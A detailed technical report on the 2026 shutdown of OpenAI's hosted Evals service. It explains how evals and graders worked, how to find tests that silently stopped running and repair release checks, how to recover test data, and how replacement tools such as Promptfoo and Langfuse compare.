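# The shutdown of OpenAI's hosted Evals service and how to move tests off it

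## How hosted Evals worked and the dates of its shutdown

On 3 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Evals, its service for testing applications built on language models, on 30 November 2026. Developers had used the service since October 2024 to store their tests, run them and read the scores on OpenAI's platform, at first through a browser dashboard and later also through an API. This report calls the service "hosted Evals" to distinguish it from an older open-source OpenAI project, also named Evals, that is not part of the closure.

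OpenAI (2026) recommends continuing the work in Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool. Two related products had the same closing date: Agent Builder, a visual tool for assembling AI agents, and reusable prompt objects, prompts stored on OpenAI's platform under an identifier. OpenAI's *Changelog* covers all three shutdowns in a single entry dated 3 June.

### What an eval is for

An eval is a repeatable test that feeds a set of inputs to an AI application and scores the outputs. Each input is a test case, and developers often store the expected answer with it. A grader is the rule, program or model that scores an output. A run executes the eval once on all its test cases with a given model and prompt (the instructions the model receives).

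Developers need such tests because a language model is hard to check by reading a few answers. A new sentence in the prompt may fix the case it was written for and break others that nobody checked. Running the same test cases before and after the change shows both effects. In its guide to the service, OpenAI compares the method to behaviour-driven development, in which programmers specify how a system should behave before they build it.

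Developers also commonly run evals when they change models, often because they have no choice about changing. OpenAI regularly retires older models. GPT-5 and o3 leave the API on 11 December 2026, eleven days after hosted Evals closes, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 follow on 14 January 2027, so many of the service's users have a reason to run an eval around the time it closes. OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to both the old and the new model and compare outputs, speed and cost before they switch.

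A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a fault in how two of its new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, processed images. It recommended in its changelog that developers whose applications take image inputs rerun their evaluations.

### OpenAI's ticket example, step by step

The worked example in OpenAI's guide is an application that sorts IT support tickets into Hardware, Software or Other. The application sends the model two messages. The developer message describes the task, names the categories and ends with the instruction "Respond with only one of those words." The user message contains the text of a ticket, such as a complaint that a monitor won't turn on.

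To test this, a developer first created the eval itself, which had two main parts. One was `data_source_config`, a schema: a formal description of the fields that every test case must have. The other was `testing_criteria`, the list of graders. In the format that OpenAI's *Create eval* reference sets out, the ticket eval looks like this:

```json
{
  "data_source_config": {
    "type": "custom",
    "item_schema": {
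      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "ticket_text":   { "type": "string" },
        "correct_label": { "type": "string" }
      },
      "required": ["ticket_text", "correct_label"]
    },
    "include_sample_schema": true
  },
  "testing_criteria": [
    {
      "type": "string_check",
      "name": "Match output to human label",
      "input": "{{ sample.output_text }}",
      "operation": "eq",
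      "reference": "{{ item.correct_label }}"
    }
  ]
}
```

Every test case has two text fields, one for the ticket and one for the label a person gave it. The `include_sample_schema` setting configures the platform to also expect the answers that the model will generate during a run. OpenAI calls each of these answers a sample.

The expressions in double curly braces are templates, placeholders that the platform filled in for each test case. The prefix `item` refers to the stored test data, and `sample` refers to the model's output. For example, `{{ item.correct_label }}` stood for the human label in the current row of test data, and `{{ sample.output_text }}` stood for the text the model had just produced. OpenAI's *Graders* guide also lists structured JSON output, audio and the model's tool calls (requests to use outside functions such as a search) among the values available under `sample`.

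The only grader in this eval compares the two strings, and the `eq` operation requires an exact match, including capitalization. If the model answers "hardware" or adds a full stop, the test case fails even though the classification is right, which is why the last sentence of the prompt is so strict. A failure in this kind of eval may therefore come from formatting rather than a misjudged ticket.

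Next came the test data, in a JSONL file, a text file with one JSON object on each line. The first of the three lines in OpenAI's sample file reads:

```json
{ "item": { "ticket_text": "My monitor won't turn on!", "correct_label": "Hardware" } }
```

In the second ticket, labeled Software, someone cannot exit the text editor vim. In the third, labeled Other, someone asks for the best restaurants in Cleveland, which is not an IT request. The developer uploaded the file to OpenAI's platform and received an identifier for it. An eval could also take its test cases from other sources, such as logs of an application's earlier traffic, filtered by tags like `usecase=chatbot`.

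Once the eval and the file were in place, the developer started a run. The request specified the eval, the file, a model and a prompt template with `{{ item.ticket_text }}` where the ticket would go. For each line of the file, the platform filled in the ticket, sent the prompt to the model and passed the answer to the grader.

Runs were asynchronous. The API immediately confirmed that a run was queued, and the results became available after the platform had processed every row, which could take some time for a large file. A developer could check the status periodically or set up a webhook, an address to which the platform sent a message when a run succeeded, failed or was canceled.

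The eval contained the schema and the graders, a separate file contained the test cases, and the run specified the prompt and the model. This let a team try many prompts and models against one unchanged eval. A saved copy of the eval object alone is not enough to rebuild a test, because it lacks the test cases and the prompt.

The finished run in OpenAI's example had three test cases, all of which passed, with no failures or errors. Failures and errors had separate counts, so a team could tell answers that did not satisfy the grader from test cases that hit an error during the run. A second list gave the passes and failures for each grader, which helps when an eval has more than one. The response also included the number of tokens used (the fragments of text by which OpenAI bills) and a link to a results page in the dashboard.

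The sample response is useful for little beyond showing the format. The code that starts the run specifies the model gpt-6-astra, but the response lists gpt-4.1 as the run's model and gpt-4o in the usage figures. The response's timestamp corresponds to 26 March 2025, almost three weeks before gpt-4.1 reached the API on 14 April, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. OpenAI evidently updated parts of the page at different times.

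Three passes out of three would be weak evidence that a real classifier is accurate. A model that sorts 80 per cent of all tickets correctly has about a 51 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of getting three independently drawn tickets right. OpenAI likewise says that real applications will often need more criteria, different prompts and other data sets.

### The grader types

The exact match in the ticket example is the simplest way to score an output. The API accepted five types of grader in an eval, and a developer could list several together. Each returned a grade between 0 and 1. For graders that could give partial credit, the developer could set a pass threshold to convert the grade to a pass or a fail.

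String check (`string_check`) compares two pieces of text and returns 0 or 1. It has four operations: `eq` for an exact match, `ne` for no match, `like` for an output that contains the reference text, and `ilike` for the same test ignoring case. One list in OpenAI's guide spells `ne` as `neq`, but the API reference uses `ne`, so a script that reads old eval definitions should look for `ne`.

Text similarity (`text_similarity`) measures how close an output comes to a reference answer. It suits longer answers, where two good versions rarely agree word for word. The API offered eleven metrics:

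- `fuzzy_match` compares the strings approximately, so that small misspellings cost little.
- `bleu`, `gleu` and `meteor` come from research on machine translation and score the overlap in wording.
- The six `rouge` metrics, familiar from work on summaries, count shared sequences of one to five words or look for the longest sequence in common.
- `cosine` first converts both texts into vectors with an OpenAI embedding model, text-embedding-3-large, and compares the vectors, so it can recognise a similar meaning in different words.

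Among the text similarity metrics, only `cosine` compares embeddings, although OpenAI's *Getting started with datasets* describes text similarity in general that way in its table of dashboard graders. The metric name stored with the grader is a safer guide to what a given score meant.

The scoring model (`score_model`) is a language model that reads the output and returns a number, following the developer's instructions. In OpenAI's example, it gives 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference, 0.5 if they are somewhat similar in meaning and 0 otherwise, and the pass threshold is 0.5. The platform also asked the model for its reasoning steps. It clipped numbers to the permitted range, which was 0 to 1 unless the developer chose another, and counted any non-numeric result as 0.

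The labelling model (`label_model`) is also a language model, but it picks a label from a list. The developer decided which labels counted as a pass. The sample request in the API reference labels statements positive, neutral or negative and passes only the positive ones. This type works for qualities that are easier to name than to measure, such as whether a reply is concise or verbose.

Both model-based types depended on a second model besides the one under test, and those models also have retirement dates. OpenAI lists nine models that could serve in a model grader, all from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its record of retired products, shows that four of the nine (o1, o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano) were due to leave the API on 23 October 2026, eight days before hosted Evals became read-only. The o3 model is due to leave on 11 December, and the remaining four, all versions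 of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on 14 January 2027. A team that copies such a grader word for word into another tool will soon need a different model to run it, if it does not already.

A Python grader (`python`) ran the developer's own code, which had to contain a function called `grade`. This function received the model's output and the test case and returned a number. In its dashboard guide, OpenAI suggests using a Python grader to check that an answer has fewer than 50 words. If the code crashed or returned something other than a valid number, the grade was 0, so a bug in a grader could look like a bad answer. The code ran in a closed environment without network access and was limited to two minutes, two gigabytes of memory and a fixed set of software packages. Python graders are probably the easiest to move elsewhere because the developer wrote all of the logic, but they may rely on the package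 versions that OpenAI supplied.

A hosted eval with several graders reported a separate result for each. The API reference, also titled OpenAI's *Graders*, defines a "multigrader" object that merges the results of several graders by a formula, but OpenAI notes that multigraders served only for reinforcement fine-tuning, a way of training a model further by rewarding good answers. OpenAI's example checks a name, which may contain small misspellings, and an email address, which has to be exact, and calculates the final score as `(name + email) / 2`. The request for creating an eval accepted only the five types above, so a developer who wanted one formula over several checks would have had to write it in a Python grader.

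### From the 2023 repository to the hosted product

Much of the confusion about what has closed comes from the name Evals, which first referred to open-source software that developers download and run themselves. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the software's GitHub repository, openai/evals, to 23 January 2023. An early version of its introduction, preserved in a copy at GitHub's *Evals*, describes it as a framework "for evaluating OpenAI models" and a registry of benchmarks, or ready-made tests. The description later widened to language models in general.

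OpenAI introduced hosted Evals in beta on 1 October 2024 at its DevDay conference in San Francisco, together with a set of tools for training small models on the outputs of large ones. It charged standard model prices for the tokens an eval used. Until the end of that year, it also gave developers up to seven free evaluations a week if they agreed to share them with the company, which would use them to improve and evaluate its future models. OpenAI released the API after the dashboard. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases Evals API for systematic prompt testing* reported that the API offered the same settings as the web interface and let teams build evaluations into their own workflows. The API also let other software depend on the service without anyone opening the dashboard.

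On 6 October 2025 the product grew again. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) announced four additions, alongside the launch of Agent Builder.

Datasets were tables in the dashboard where people could enter test cases by hand or import them from a spreadsheet file, generate an output for each row and then judge it. Reviewers could rate an answer good or bad, write a critique or add their own categories. Subject experts could do this without writing code, and OpenAI recommended that they do the annotating. Much of what teams put into datasets was therefore human judgement, which is harder to recreate than a grader's settings. Several versions of a prompt could share one table, each in its own tab. To run a test at scale or track performance over time, developers exported the dataset to a full eval.

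The prompt optimizer used those annotations and the graders' results to generate an improved version of the prompt. Trace grading applied graders to a trace, the record of the steps an agent takes to reach an answer, such as model calls and tool use. Grading only the final answer can show a developer that an agent failed, but the trace may also let them find the step where it went wrong.

The fourth addition let developers test models from other companies. According to OpenAI's *Evaluate external models*, they could choose models from Google, Anthropic, Together and Fireworks without an account at those firms, and OpenAI paid for the usage up to a monthly limit of $5 to $200, depending on the customer's tier. They could also connect their own endpoint, for example for a model they hosted themselves, if it followed OpenAI's Chat Completions API format. Tool calls did not work with external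 models, so the feature was of limited use for comparing agents.

The repository and the hosted product existed side by side throughout, and even people who work with them daily have to ask which one is meant. When cboisen tried to find the export function in the web interface in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one reply asked whether the problem concerned the newer platform or "the older openai/evals GitHub framework". The closure notice lists the dashboard, the API and the graders for eval workflows, but not the repository. A team that runs tests with a downloaded copy can keep doing so after the shutdown, though tests that call a model OpenAI has retired will fail.

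It is unclear whether the repository is still actively developed. In May 2025 Ecosyste.ms listed it as not archived (its owner had not frozen it), but the code had last changed more than four months earlier, on 18 December 2024. A later Enterprise DNA listing dates the last update to 14 April 2026. This is weak evidence of active development, because an "update" in such a listing can be as small as an edit to the project's description. The repository was apparently still public in spring 2026, but a developer thinking of moving tests to it should check its recent code changes first.

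### The timetable and what OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI wound the hosted product down in two steps after the announcement.

| Date | Step | Days after notice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June 2026 | OpenAI announces the deprecation of the Evals platform | 0 |
| 31 October 2026 | Existing evals become read-only | 150 |
| 30 November 2026 | Shutdown date for the dashboard and the API | 180 |

The read-only date at the end of October probably mattered more to working teams than the final shutdown date. Read-only normally means that users can still open their evals and past results but can't change them. It would also rule out new runs, since every run adds a record to the platform. If so, hosted tests stopped producing new scores at the end of October, and teams could use November only to copy out what they had.

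OpenAI gave fairly short notice by its own standards. It promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. That promise does not cover products, and Evals got three days less than six months. The Assistants API, an older interface for building agents, got a full year's notice before its removal in August 2026.

OpenAI's firmest statement about the closure is in the 3 June update placed above its AgentKit announcement, which says that from 30 November onward Evals and Agent Builder "will no longer be available on the OpenAI platform". On 18 November, OpenAI's deprecations page listed Evals as "Read-only", which shows that the October step had taken effect, and gave 30 November as the shutdown date. Six days later, the guide still said more cautiously that the platform "is scheduled to shut down". *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026), published by TechRepublic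 on 1 December, still described the retirement as scheduled for 30 November.

All of OpenAI's statements here date from before the closure, and Gonzales does not report that the service stopped responding on the day. There is little reason to doubt that it did. OpenAI kept to the earlier date in its timetable, and it defines "shut down" as meaning that a product "is no longer accessible". Developers can reasonably assume that hosted Evals is gone. Anyone who needs written confirmation, perhaps for an audit, can check OpenAI's changelog for an entry confirming the closure. The company published one for the Assistants API on the day that interface closed.

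Graders for fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a customer's own examples, follow a separate timetable. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI blocked fine-tuning for organisations that had never done it on the company's self-serve platform. On 2 July it extended the restriction to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new training jobs until 6 January 2027. Their existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires the base model, which for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 means 14 January 2027.

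## Finding the tests that no longer run and recovering their parts

A failed test normally stops a release or at least produces a visible error, but a test that did not run produces neither result. Gonzales warns that teams may overlook such a test when their release pipeline still reports success. A release pipeline is the automatic steps between a programmer's change and the version customers use, often including a release check that blocks the release when tests fail. A team whose release check depended on hosted Evals may have shipped every version since the end of October untested.

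The first step is to list every place the organisation used the service, including any that nobody on the current team set up.

### Where to search

Most automated uses leave one of these strings in code or configuration files:

| Search for | What it finds |
|---|---|
| `/v1/evals` | Direct requests to the API, for example in shell scripts |
| `evals.create`, `evals.runs` | Calls through OpenAI's Python and JavaScript libraries |
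| `.evals()` | Calls through the Java library |
| `eval.run.succeeded`, `eval.run.failed`, `eval.run.canceled` | Programs that waited for a webhook message about a run |
| `purpose` near `"evals"` | Scripts that uploaded test data |
| `eval_`, `evalrun_` | Stored identifiers of evals and runs |

The Java calls need their own search because OpenAI's sample code puts `.evals()` and `.runs()` on separate lines, so a search for the two together finds nothing. Some scripts also keep the API address up to `/v1` in a settings file and add the rest separately. Searching for `/evals` alone finds those scripts, but it also finds references to the open-source openai/evals repository, which the shutdown does not affect.

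The main application's code is only one place to look. Scheduled jobs often run from a separate server or a cloud provider's console. Release checks are often in hidden folders such as `.github`, which some search tools skip by default. Another team may own the program that received the webhook messages, such as a bot that posted test results in a chat channel.

Other companies' tools can hide a dependency on the Evals service. Microsoft's *OpenAI Evals* describes how PromptPex, a tool that generates tests for prompts, can create a hosted eval and start a run for each model under test. The user supplies an OpenAI key and sets `createEvalRuns` to true. PromptPex makes the calls itself, so the user's own code may contain none of the strings in the table. If the company logs its outgoing network traffic, it can find such tools by searching the logs for requests to `/v1/evals`.

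No search will find the tests that people ran by hand in the dashboard, many of them in its Datasets tab, so someone has to ask the product managers, support staff and subject experts who ran them. Some of these people will not know the name Evals, so it is better to ask whether they ever opened OpenAI's site to check answers before a release, which inputs they tried and where the file is now. Release checklists and browser bookmarks may help them remember.

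Dashboard users may not know about the automated tests either. In February 2026, a user reported on OpenAI's developer forum that evals created through the API could not be opened in the dashboard. Nobody replied, so the problem may have been rare, but the report is a reason to do both the search and the interviews.

For each test, the inventory should record what it checked, who relied on it, whether it could block a release and when it last produced a real score. That date may be earlier than 31 October, when existing evals became read-only. A grader that used o3-mini, for instance, probably stopped working on 23 October, when OpenAI was due to retire that model. Every release after the last real score needs rechecking.

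### Three silent failures

The first kind of silent failure comes from a script that catches the API's error and carries on. Programmers often write scripts this way on purpose, so that a brief outage at OpenAI does not hold up an urgent fix. The script logs a warning and exits normally. Most pipelines use a step's exit code, a number that signals success or failure, to determine whether it passed, so they mark this step as passed. That is reasonable during a brief outage, but after a permanent shutdown the step passes for every release even though the tests never run.

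The second kind affects jobs that wait for a notification. Every webhook message from hosted Evals concerned an existing run, so a run that never starts produces none. If the job blocks the release until a success message arrives, the release hangs and someone investigates. The team gets no warning if the job lets the release through and reverses it only on `eval.run.failed`, or if it stops waiting after an hour and continues.

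The third kind is a check whose only condition is that the number of failures equals zero. Take the support-ticket eval with its three test cases. A script sets its failure count to 0, requests the results and adds one for each failed case. With the service closed there are no results to count:

- tests expected: 3
- tests run: 0
- tests failed: 0
- decision: release approved

The same check was already flawed before the shutdown. A run's record counted technical errors under `errored`, not `failed`, so a run in which all three cases hit errors also had zero failures.

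| What happened | Total | Errored | Failed | Passed | Rule: failed = 0 | Rule: total = passed = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers correct | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Approve | Approve |
| One wrong answer | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Block | Block |
| Every case hit an error | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Approve | Block |
| Nothing ran | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Approve | Block |

### Repairing the release check

The repair is to require that the number of tests run equals the number expected, and to treat a missing result as a failure. With the field names that hosted Evals used, the rule looks like this in Python:

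```python
EXPECTED = 3

def release_allowed(run):
    if run is None or run["status"] != "completed":
        return False
    counts = run["result_counts"]
    return counts["total"] == EXPECTED and counts["passed"] == EXPECTED
```

The same logic will work in any replacement tool, though the field names will differ. The pipeline must also stop when the function returns `False` or crashes, so the script that calls it should not catch errors and continue.

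The expected number of tests has to come from somewhere other than the results, because a script that compares the run's `total` with itself will always find a match. Counting the lines in the test file is better, but it won't catch a file that someone has accidentally cut in half. A fixed number in the code, which a programmer updates by hand when adding tests, catches that too.

Large test sets rarely pass completely, so teams often require a minimum pass rate instead. This rate should be calculated as a share of the tests expected. If a team expects 200 tests but only 20 run and 19 of those pass, dividing by the tests run gives 95 per cent, while dividing by the tests expected gives 9.5 per cent.

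Counting does not reveal a grader that passes everything, which can easily happen when someone rebuilds it in a new tool. A test that is meant to fail covers this. For the ticket eval, it could be one more line in the data file:

```json
{ "item": { "ticket_text": "My monitor won't turn on!", "correct_label": "MUST_FAIL" } }
```

The prompt allows only Hardware, Software or Other, so no valid answer can match this label. The check should now expect three passes and one failure, and the failure must be this case. If the case passes, the grader is broken and the release should stop. Each grader needs its own case that should fail. For a model judge (a language model used as a grader), this could be a stored answer that is plainly wrong.

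Removing the API key once on a trial branch is also a useful test of the whole pipeline. If the check has been repaired, it will block the release.

### What survives of each eval

An eval had several parts, and OpenAI's platform may not have held the only copy of each.

| Part | Where a copy may survive | What to do if it is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | The original spreadsheet or JSONL file; saved results, which repeat each input; the application's traffic logs | Collect new cases from real use and past bugs, and have a person write the expected answers |
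| Prompt | The application's code and its version history; saved records of runs | Use the prompt that the application uses today |
| Model settings | The script that started the runs; saved records of runs | Use the application's current settings and start a new series of scores |
| Graders | The script that created the eval; a saved copy of the eval object | Rewrite them from the test's purpose and check them against examples that a person has judged |
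| Past results and human ratings | Dashboard exports; API downloads; reports, screenshots and chat messages | Run the current version to get a new baseline, and ask reviewers to rate a sample again |

A prompt is most at risk if the team stored it as a reusable prompt object, because those objects had the same shutdown date as Evals. In that case, the application code's version history will contain only the prompt's identifier.

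Old pipeline logs are a good place to start, and checking them is urgent because many systems delete logs after a few weeks or months. When a script started a run or checked its status, the API returned a record of that run containing the prompt template with its placeholders, the model, any sampling settings, the names of the graders and the identifier of the test file. If the script printed this response, its log contains most of the eval, but not the graders' full definitions, which were part of the eval object.

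Saved results can supply much of what is still missing. According to OpenAI's *Output Items*, the API's entry for each test case included the input row, the messages sent to the model, the model's name, its output and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the output varies. It also included each grader's name, score and verdict, and optionally its type. A developer can copy the test cases directly from these entries and recover the prompt template by comparing the messages in two of them, since the wording they share is the template and the rest came from the test data.

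The scores can also help narrow down a lost pass threshold. If an answer that scored 0.78 failed and one that scored 0.81 passed, the threshold lay between them. A model grader's instructions are harder to recover, because the entry had no dedicated field for them.

A saved file may be incomplete, so it is safer to check it before relying on it. In April 2025, the dashboard's export button disappeared for newer evals when OpenAI switched the dashboard to its new API. In the forum thread *Evals framework UI features changed not able to download results*, a reply apparently from OpenAI's staff pointed users to the API instead. The user who had asked then found that one request returned at most 100 of the run's roughly 800 items. A file with exactly 100 rows may therefore contain the results of only one request. The `total` in the run's record shows how many rows there should be.

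Old results from applications that search documents also lack the passages the model read. *Evals API*, a forum post from March 2026, reports that the field for the search results was empty in the API, the dashboard and the dashboard export, even when the search had clearly found something. The results preserve the question and the answer, but to reconstruct the passages, the team would have to repeat the search on the documents as they stood at the time.

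### Whether uploaded test files can still be downloaded

If a team uploaded its test data and kept no copy, the file may well still be on OpenAI's servers. The closure notice does not list uploaded files, which belong to the separate Files API. By default, OpenAI keeps uploaded files until someone deletes them, except batch files, which expire after 30 days.

Uploaded eval data may not be downloadable. OpenAI gives each uploaded file a purpose, which for eval data was `evals`. In the forum thread *File uploads error*, a member posted a table of what each purpose allows, and it lists `evals` files as uploadable but not downloadable. The table is unofficial, but it fits the errors that started the thread, in which the API refused to return files with two other purposes that the table also marks as upload-only. In *Feature Request*, a developer asked OpenAI to publish a definitive list of what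 can be downloaded, which suggests that there was none. OpenAI's *Retrieve file content* gives the download command and mentions no excluded purposes.

The download will probably be refused, but trying takes one line of Python:

```python
content = client.files.content("YOUR_FILE_ID")
```

The identifier may be in the script that started the runs or in an old run record. Otherwise, `client.files.list()` returns the account's files. Going through the whole list is safer than filtering it by purpose, because OpenAI's *Files* does not include `evals` among the purposes it names.

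Even if the download fails, the list still gives each file's name, size in bytes and upload time. A colleague who knows that the missing file was called `tickets.jsonl` and when it was uploaded has a fair chance of finding the original on a laptop or shared drive. If the size matches to the byte, it is very likely the same file.

### The Promptfoo export that users could not find

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's migration guide mentioned a button that would export an eval as a runnable Promptfoo configuration, so some developers expected to avoid this reconstruction. Forum user cboisen followed the guide, could not find the button and asked on OpenAI's forum whether the feature existed yet. Another member pointed to an Export option in a menu beside the eval, but it produced only a JSONL file.

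A later reply, signed Mark G., described two kinds of export. A runnable configuration would include the prompts, models, test cases and assertions (Promptfoo's name for scoring rules), while the JSONL file contained only the results of a completed run. Mark G. added that some types of eval could not be exported as a configuration, and asked which page cboisen was exporting from. The thread was last active on 3 July, and nobody in it reported finding the button.

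By October, OpenAI's guide described only how to recreate an eval by hand and stated that this "does not require an OpenAI Evals export feature". OpenAI may have withdrawn the export or never released it to everyone. A team that clicked Export before the shutdown should open the file to check whether it contains a working test. A JSONL file of results cannot be run in Promptfoo, as Mark G. said, but it may still contain the inputs and outputs, which often take the most work to replace.

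Some guides gave an earlier export deadline than OpenAI did. The mcp.directory guide *OpenAI is winding down Agent Builder and Evals* advised readers to treat 31 October as the real deadline. That was sensible, but read-only access should have allowed copying until the end of November, so there is no reason to distrust a copy just because it was made in November.

### The order of work

Teams should repair the release checks first, because this takes little time and stops further untested releases. Until a replacement test is running, the check should either block the release or require a named person to approve it. Teams should then copy the pipeline logs and any other records that will soon be deleted, before moving any tests.

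The team should first move the tests that catch the most harmful regressions, meaning changes that break something that used to work. To rank the tests in the inventory, the team can ask what would happen if the behaviour each one checks broke today and nobody noticed for a month.

1. **Harm that is hard to undo.** These tests check, for example, that a health application does not give dangerous advice, that a support bot does not reveal one customer's data to another, or that an agent does not make payments without permission.
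2. **Costly mistakes that can be corrected.** Examples are wrong prices, misquoted refund rules and support tickets sent to the wrong team.
3. **Lower quality.** These tests cover matters such as tone and length.
4. **Tests whose results nobody acted on.** The team can usually drop these.

A test can move up within its group if users would not report the problem it catches, or if the application is about to change models. Output in a broken format often crashes another program within minutes, while a slightly wrong refund rule can go unnoticed for weeks. Applications that use GPT-5 or o3 must switch by 11 December, and their tests are needed before then. To find shutdown dates for other models, a script can check the optional `shutdown_date` field in the OpenAI API's model list for every model in the inventory, including those used as graders.

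Moving one simple test first is a good way to try out the new tool. After that, the team should follow the ranking, even if the most important test has lost most of its parts. In that case, the team can write ten new test cases from known incidents and run them before each release while it looks for the old set. If a regression breaks a fifth of all answers, ten independently drawn cases have about an 89 per cent chance of including at least one failure (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If it breaks one answer in twenty, the chance is only about 40 per cent, so the ten cases are a stopgap until the full set is back.

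## Choosing where the tests should run now

Former users of hosted Evals can move their tests to Promptfoo, to another company's hosted platform, to a different open-source framework or into their own test code. The support-ticket eval would run in any of them. The biggest practical difference is who can read and edit the tests, so a team should decide who needs that access before it compares features.

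Promptfoo is a command-line program. A developer describes the prompts, models, test cases and scoring rules in a text file, runs the program and opens the results in a browser. OpenAI warns in its migration guide that this workflow does not simply reproduce the old dashboard.

Langfuse, Braintrust and LangSmith are closer to what hosted Evals offered. They keep test data and results in a shared web interface, and they also record what an application does in production. DeepEval and Inspect are Python libraries. The startup Confident AI develops DeepEval, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, develops Inspect.

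Langfuse and DeepEval are still available. Langfuse's changelog lists several new features in a single week. Confident AI's changelog shows weekly updates in July 2026, and Ganglani (2026) still treated DeepEval as a current choice in *LLM Eval Frameworks Compared* on 23 November. Braintrust, LangSmith and Inspect were all available in 2025, but their features and terms may have changed since, so a team should check the current documentation before choosing one. Ganglani also covers lm-evaluation-harness, but that tool mainly runs standard benchmarks on models and is a poor substitute for tests of a particular application.

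### Who edits the tests

If only programmers work on the tests, a configuration file is an advantage because it sits beside the application's code and colleagues review changes to it as they would changes to the code.

People who don't program can contribute test cases to Promptfoo because it reads them from spreadsheets. Willison (2025) describes how Dave Guarino used it to test whether models answer questions about food stamps correctly. The rules vary by state. For example, all applicants in Texas face limits on their assets, but most in California do not. An expert in benefits law can add such cases to a Google Sheet without editing the configuration.

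Reviewing the answers is harder to arrange. Promptfoo's viewer normally runs on the developer's machine, so colleagues see the results only if someone shares them. In Langfuse, product managers and subject experts can compare outputs, rate them and edit test cases in the browser, which makes it a closer replacement for the Datasets tab in OpenAI's dashboard. Braintrust and LangSmith had similar review screens in 2025. DeepEval and Inspect tests are Python code, although Confident AI sells a web platform for DeepEval.

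Much of the case for Langfuse over Promptfoo comes from Langfuse, which has an interest in the comparison. In its migration guide, however, the company is fairly frank about the drawbacks. Promptfoo has more than 30 ready-made types of scoring rule, and developers must code some of these themselves in Langfuse. Promptfoo also tests every combination of prompt and model automatically, while Langfuse users have to write a loop to do this.

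### Where prompts and outputs go

Promptfoo keeps the program, the test file and the stored results on your machine by default. Its advertised claim that evals run entirely locally and "your prompts never leave your machine" is true only if the model also runs there. When a test uses a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, every prompt goes to that company, and using a model as a judge may send the answers to a second company.

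Teams connected to Promptfoo's own cloud service are an exception, because the company turned on sharing by default for them in September 2025, according to its *Release Notes*. A team with confidential test data should check this setting before its first run.

Langfuse stores prompts, outputs and scores on its own cloud, or on the customer's servers if the customer installs Langfuse there. Braintrust and LangSmith offered similar arrangements to large customers in 2025. DeepEval, Inspect and a team's own code can all keep results on local machines, but their prompts still go to whichever company runs the model.

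### Models, agents and production records

Promptfoo supports more model providers than hosted Evals did. It works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Azure, Amazon Bedrock, models on a local machine and any custom endpoint. The Python libraries can test any model that the team's code can call.

For agents, what the test calls matters more than the list of suppliers. A test that sends a prompt straight to a model misses faults in the application's search, tools and other code. Langfuse runs the application itself, and Promptfoo can too if the developer connects it to the application instead of the model. In October 2025 Promptfoo added direct support for agents built with OpenAI's Agents SDK, a code library, or Anthropic's equivalent. It can also score an agent's trace by the number of steps, their duration or the errors in them. DeepEval can test individual components of an agent. Inspect is a strong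 candidate for agents that run code or change files, because it can confine them to a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no damage.

Promptfoo is weakest at working with production logs. A team that finds a bad answer in its logs has to copy the case into the test file. Langfuse keeps logs and tests in one system, so a reviewer can turn a real conversation into a test case. Former hosted Evals users who built tests from logged traffic will probably miss this feature most if they move to Promptfoo.

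### What the tests cost

Promptfoo, DeepEval, Inspect and the core of Langfuse are free to download. Promptfoo also has a paid tier for large companies. A company that runs Langfuse on its own servers needs staff time to maintain a database and install updates.

Model charges are extra. Suppose an eval has 200 test cases, each with 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens. At the prices in OpenAI's changelog, one run costs about 4 cents with GPT-6 Luna and 80 cents with GPT-6.1 Sol. Twenty runs a day over 22 working days come to about $18 a month with Luna and $352 with Sol. Adding a model judge would double these figures if it had the same prices and used as many input and output tokens as the model under test.

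These charges are much the same in every tool. OpenAI no longer pays for former users' limited tests of other companies' models, so a team needs its own account with each supplier.

### Writing the test code in-house

A short script is enough for a simple eval. This one runs the support-ticket eval on the three original test cases:

```python
import json
from openai import OpenAI

client = OpenAI()
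prompt = open("prompt.txt").read()
cases = [json.loads(line)["item"] for line in open("tickets.jsonl")]

passed = 0
for case in cases:
    response = client.responses.create(
        model="gpt-6-luna",
        instructions=prompt,
        input=case["ticket_text"],
    )
    passed += response.output_text == case["correct_label"]

print(f"{passed} of {len(cases)} passed")
if len(cases) != 3 or passed != 3:
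    raise SystemExit(1)
```

The script ends with an error code if a case fails or is missing, so it can serve as a release check. A team needs to do more work if it wants to run hundreds of cases at once, retry failed requests, keep a history of scores or show two answers side by side, and ready-made tools do most of this.

*Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals* (Wang, 2026) presents in-house evaluation as a competitive advantage. That is a good reason for a team to write its own test cases and grading criteria, but the team can write them in any of these tools.

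### How easily the tests could move again

Test cases are easy to move between tools, but scoring rules are harder. Langfuse's guide for teams leaving Promptfoo lists test cases and prompts as transferable. Developers have to recreate the scoring rules, and old results don't transfer. The same would probably be true of a move from Langfuse to Promptfoo.

A team can prepare for the next move by keeping its test cases in a CSV or JSONL file alongside the application's code and writing unusual graders as ordinary Python functions. Users of hosted Evals looked for an export button only after OpenAI had announced the closure, so a team that chooses another hosted platform should try the export before relying on it and schedule regular copies.

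| Option | Can non-programmers edit tests? | Where results are stored | Production records | Software cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | Yes, through spreadsheets | Local files, or a shared server | Separate | Free core, paid tier |
| Langfuse | Yes, in the browser | Langfuse's cloud or own servers | Included | Free core, paid services |
| Braintrust, LangSmith (2025) | Yes, in the browser | Supplier's cloud; own servers for some large customers | Included | Free and paid plans |
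| DeepEval | Only with Confident AI's platform | Local files, or Confident AI's cloud | Through Confident AI's platform | Free library, paid platform |
| Inspect (2025) | No | Local files | Separate | Free |
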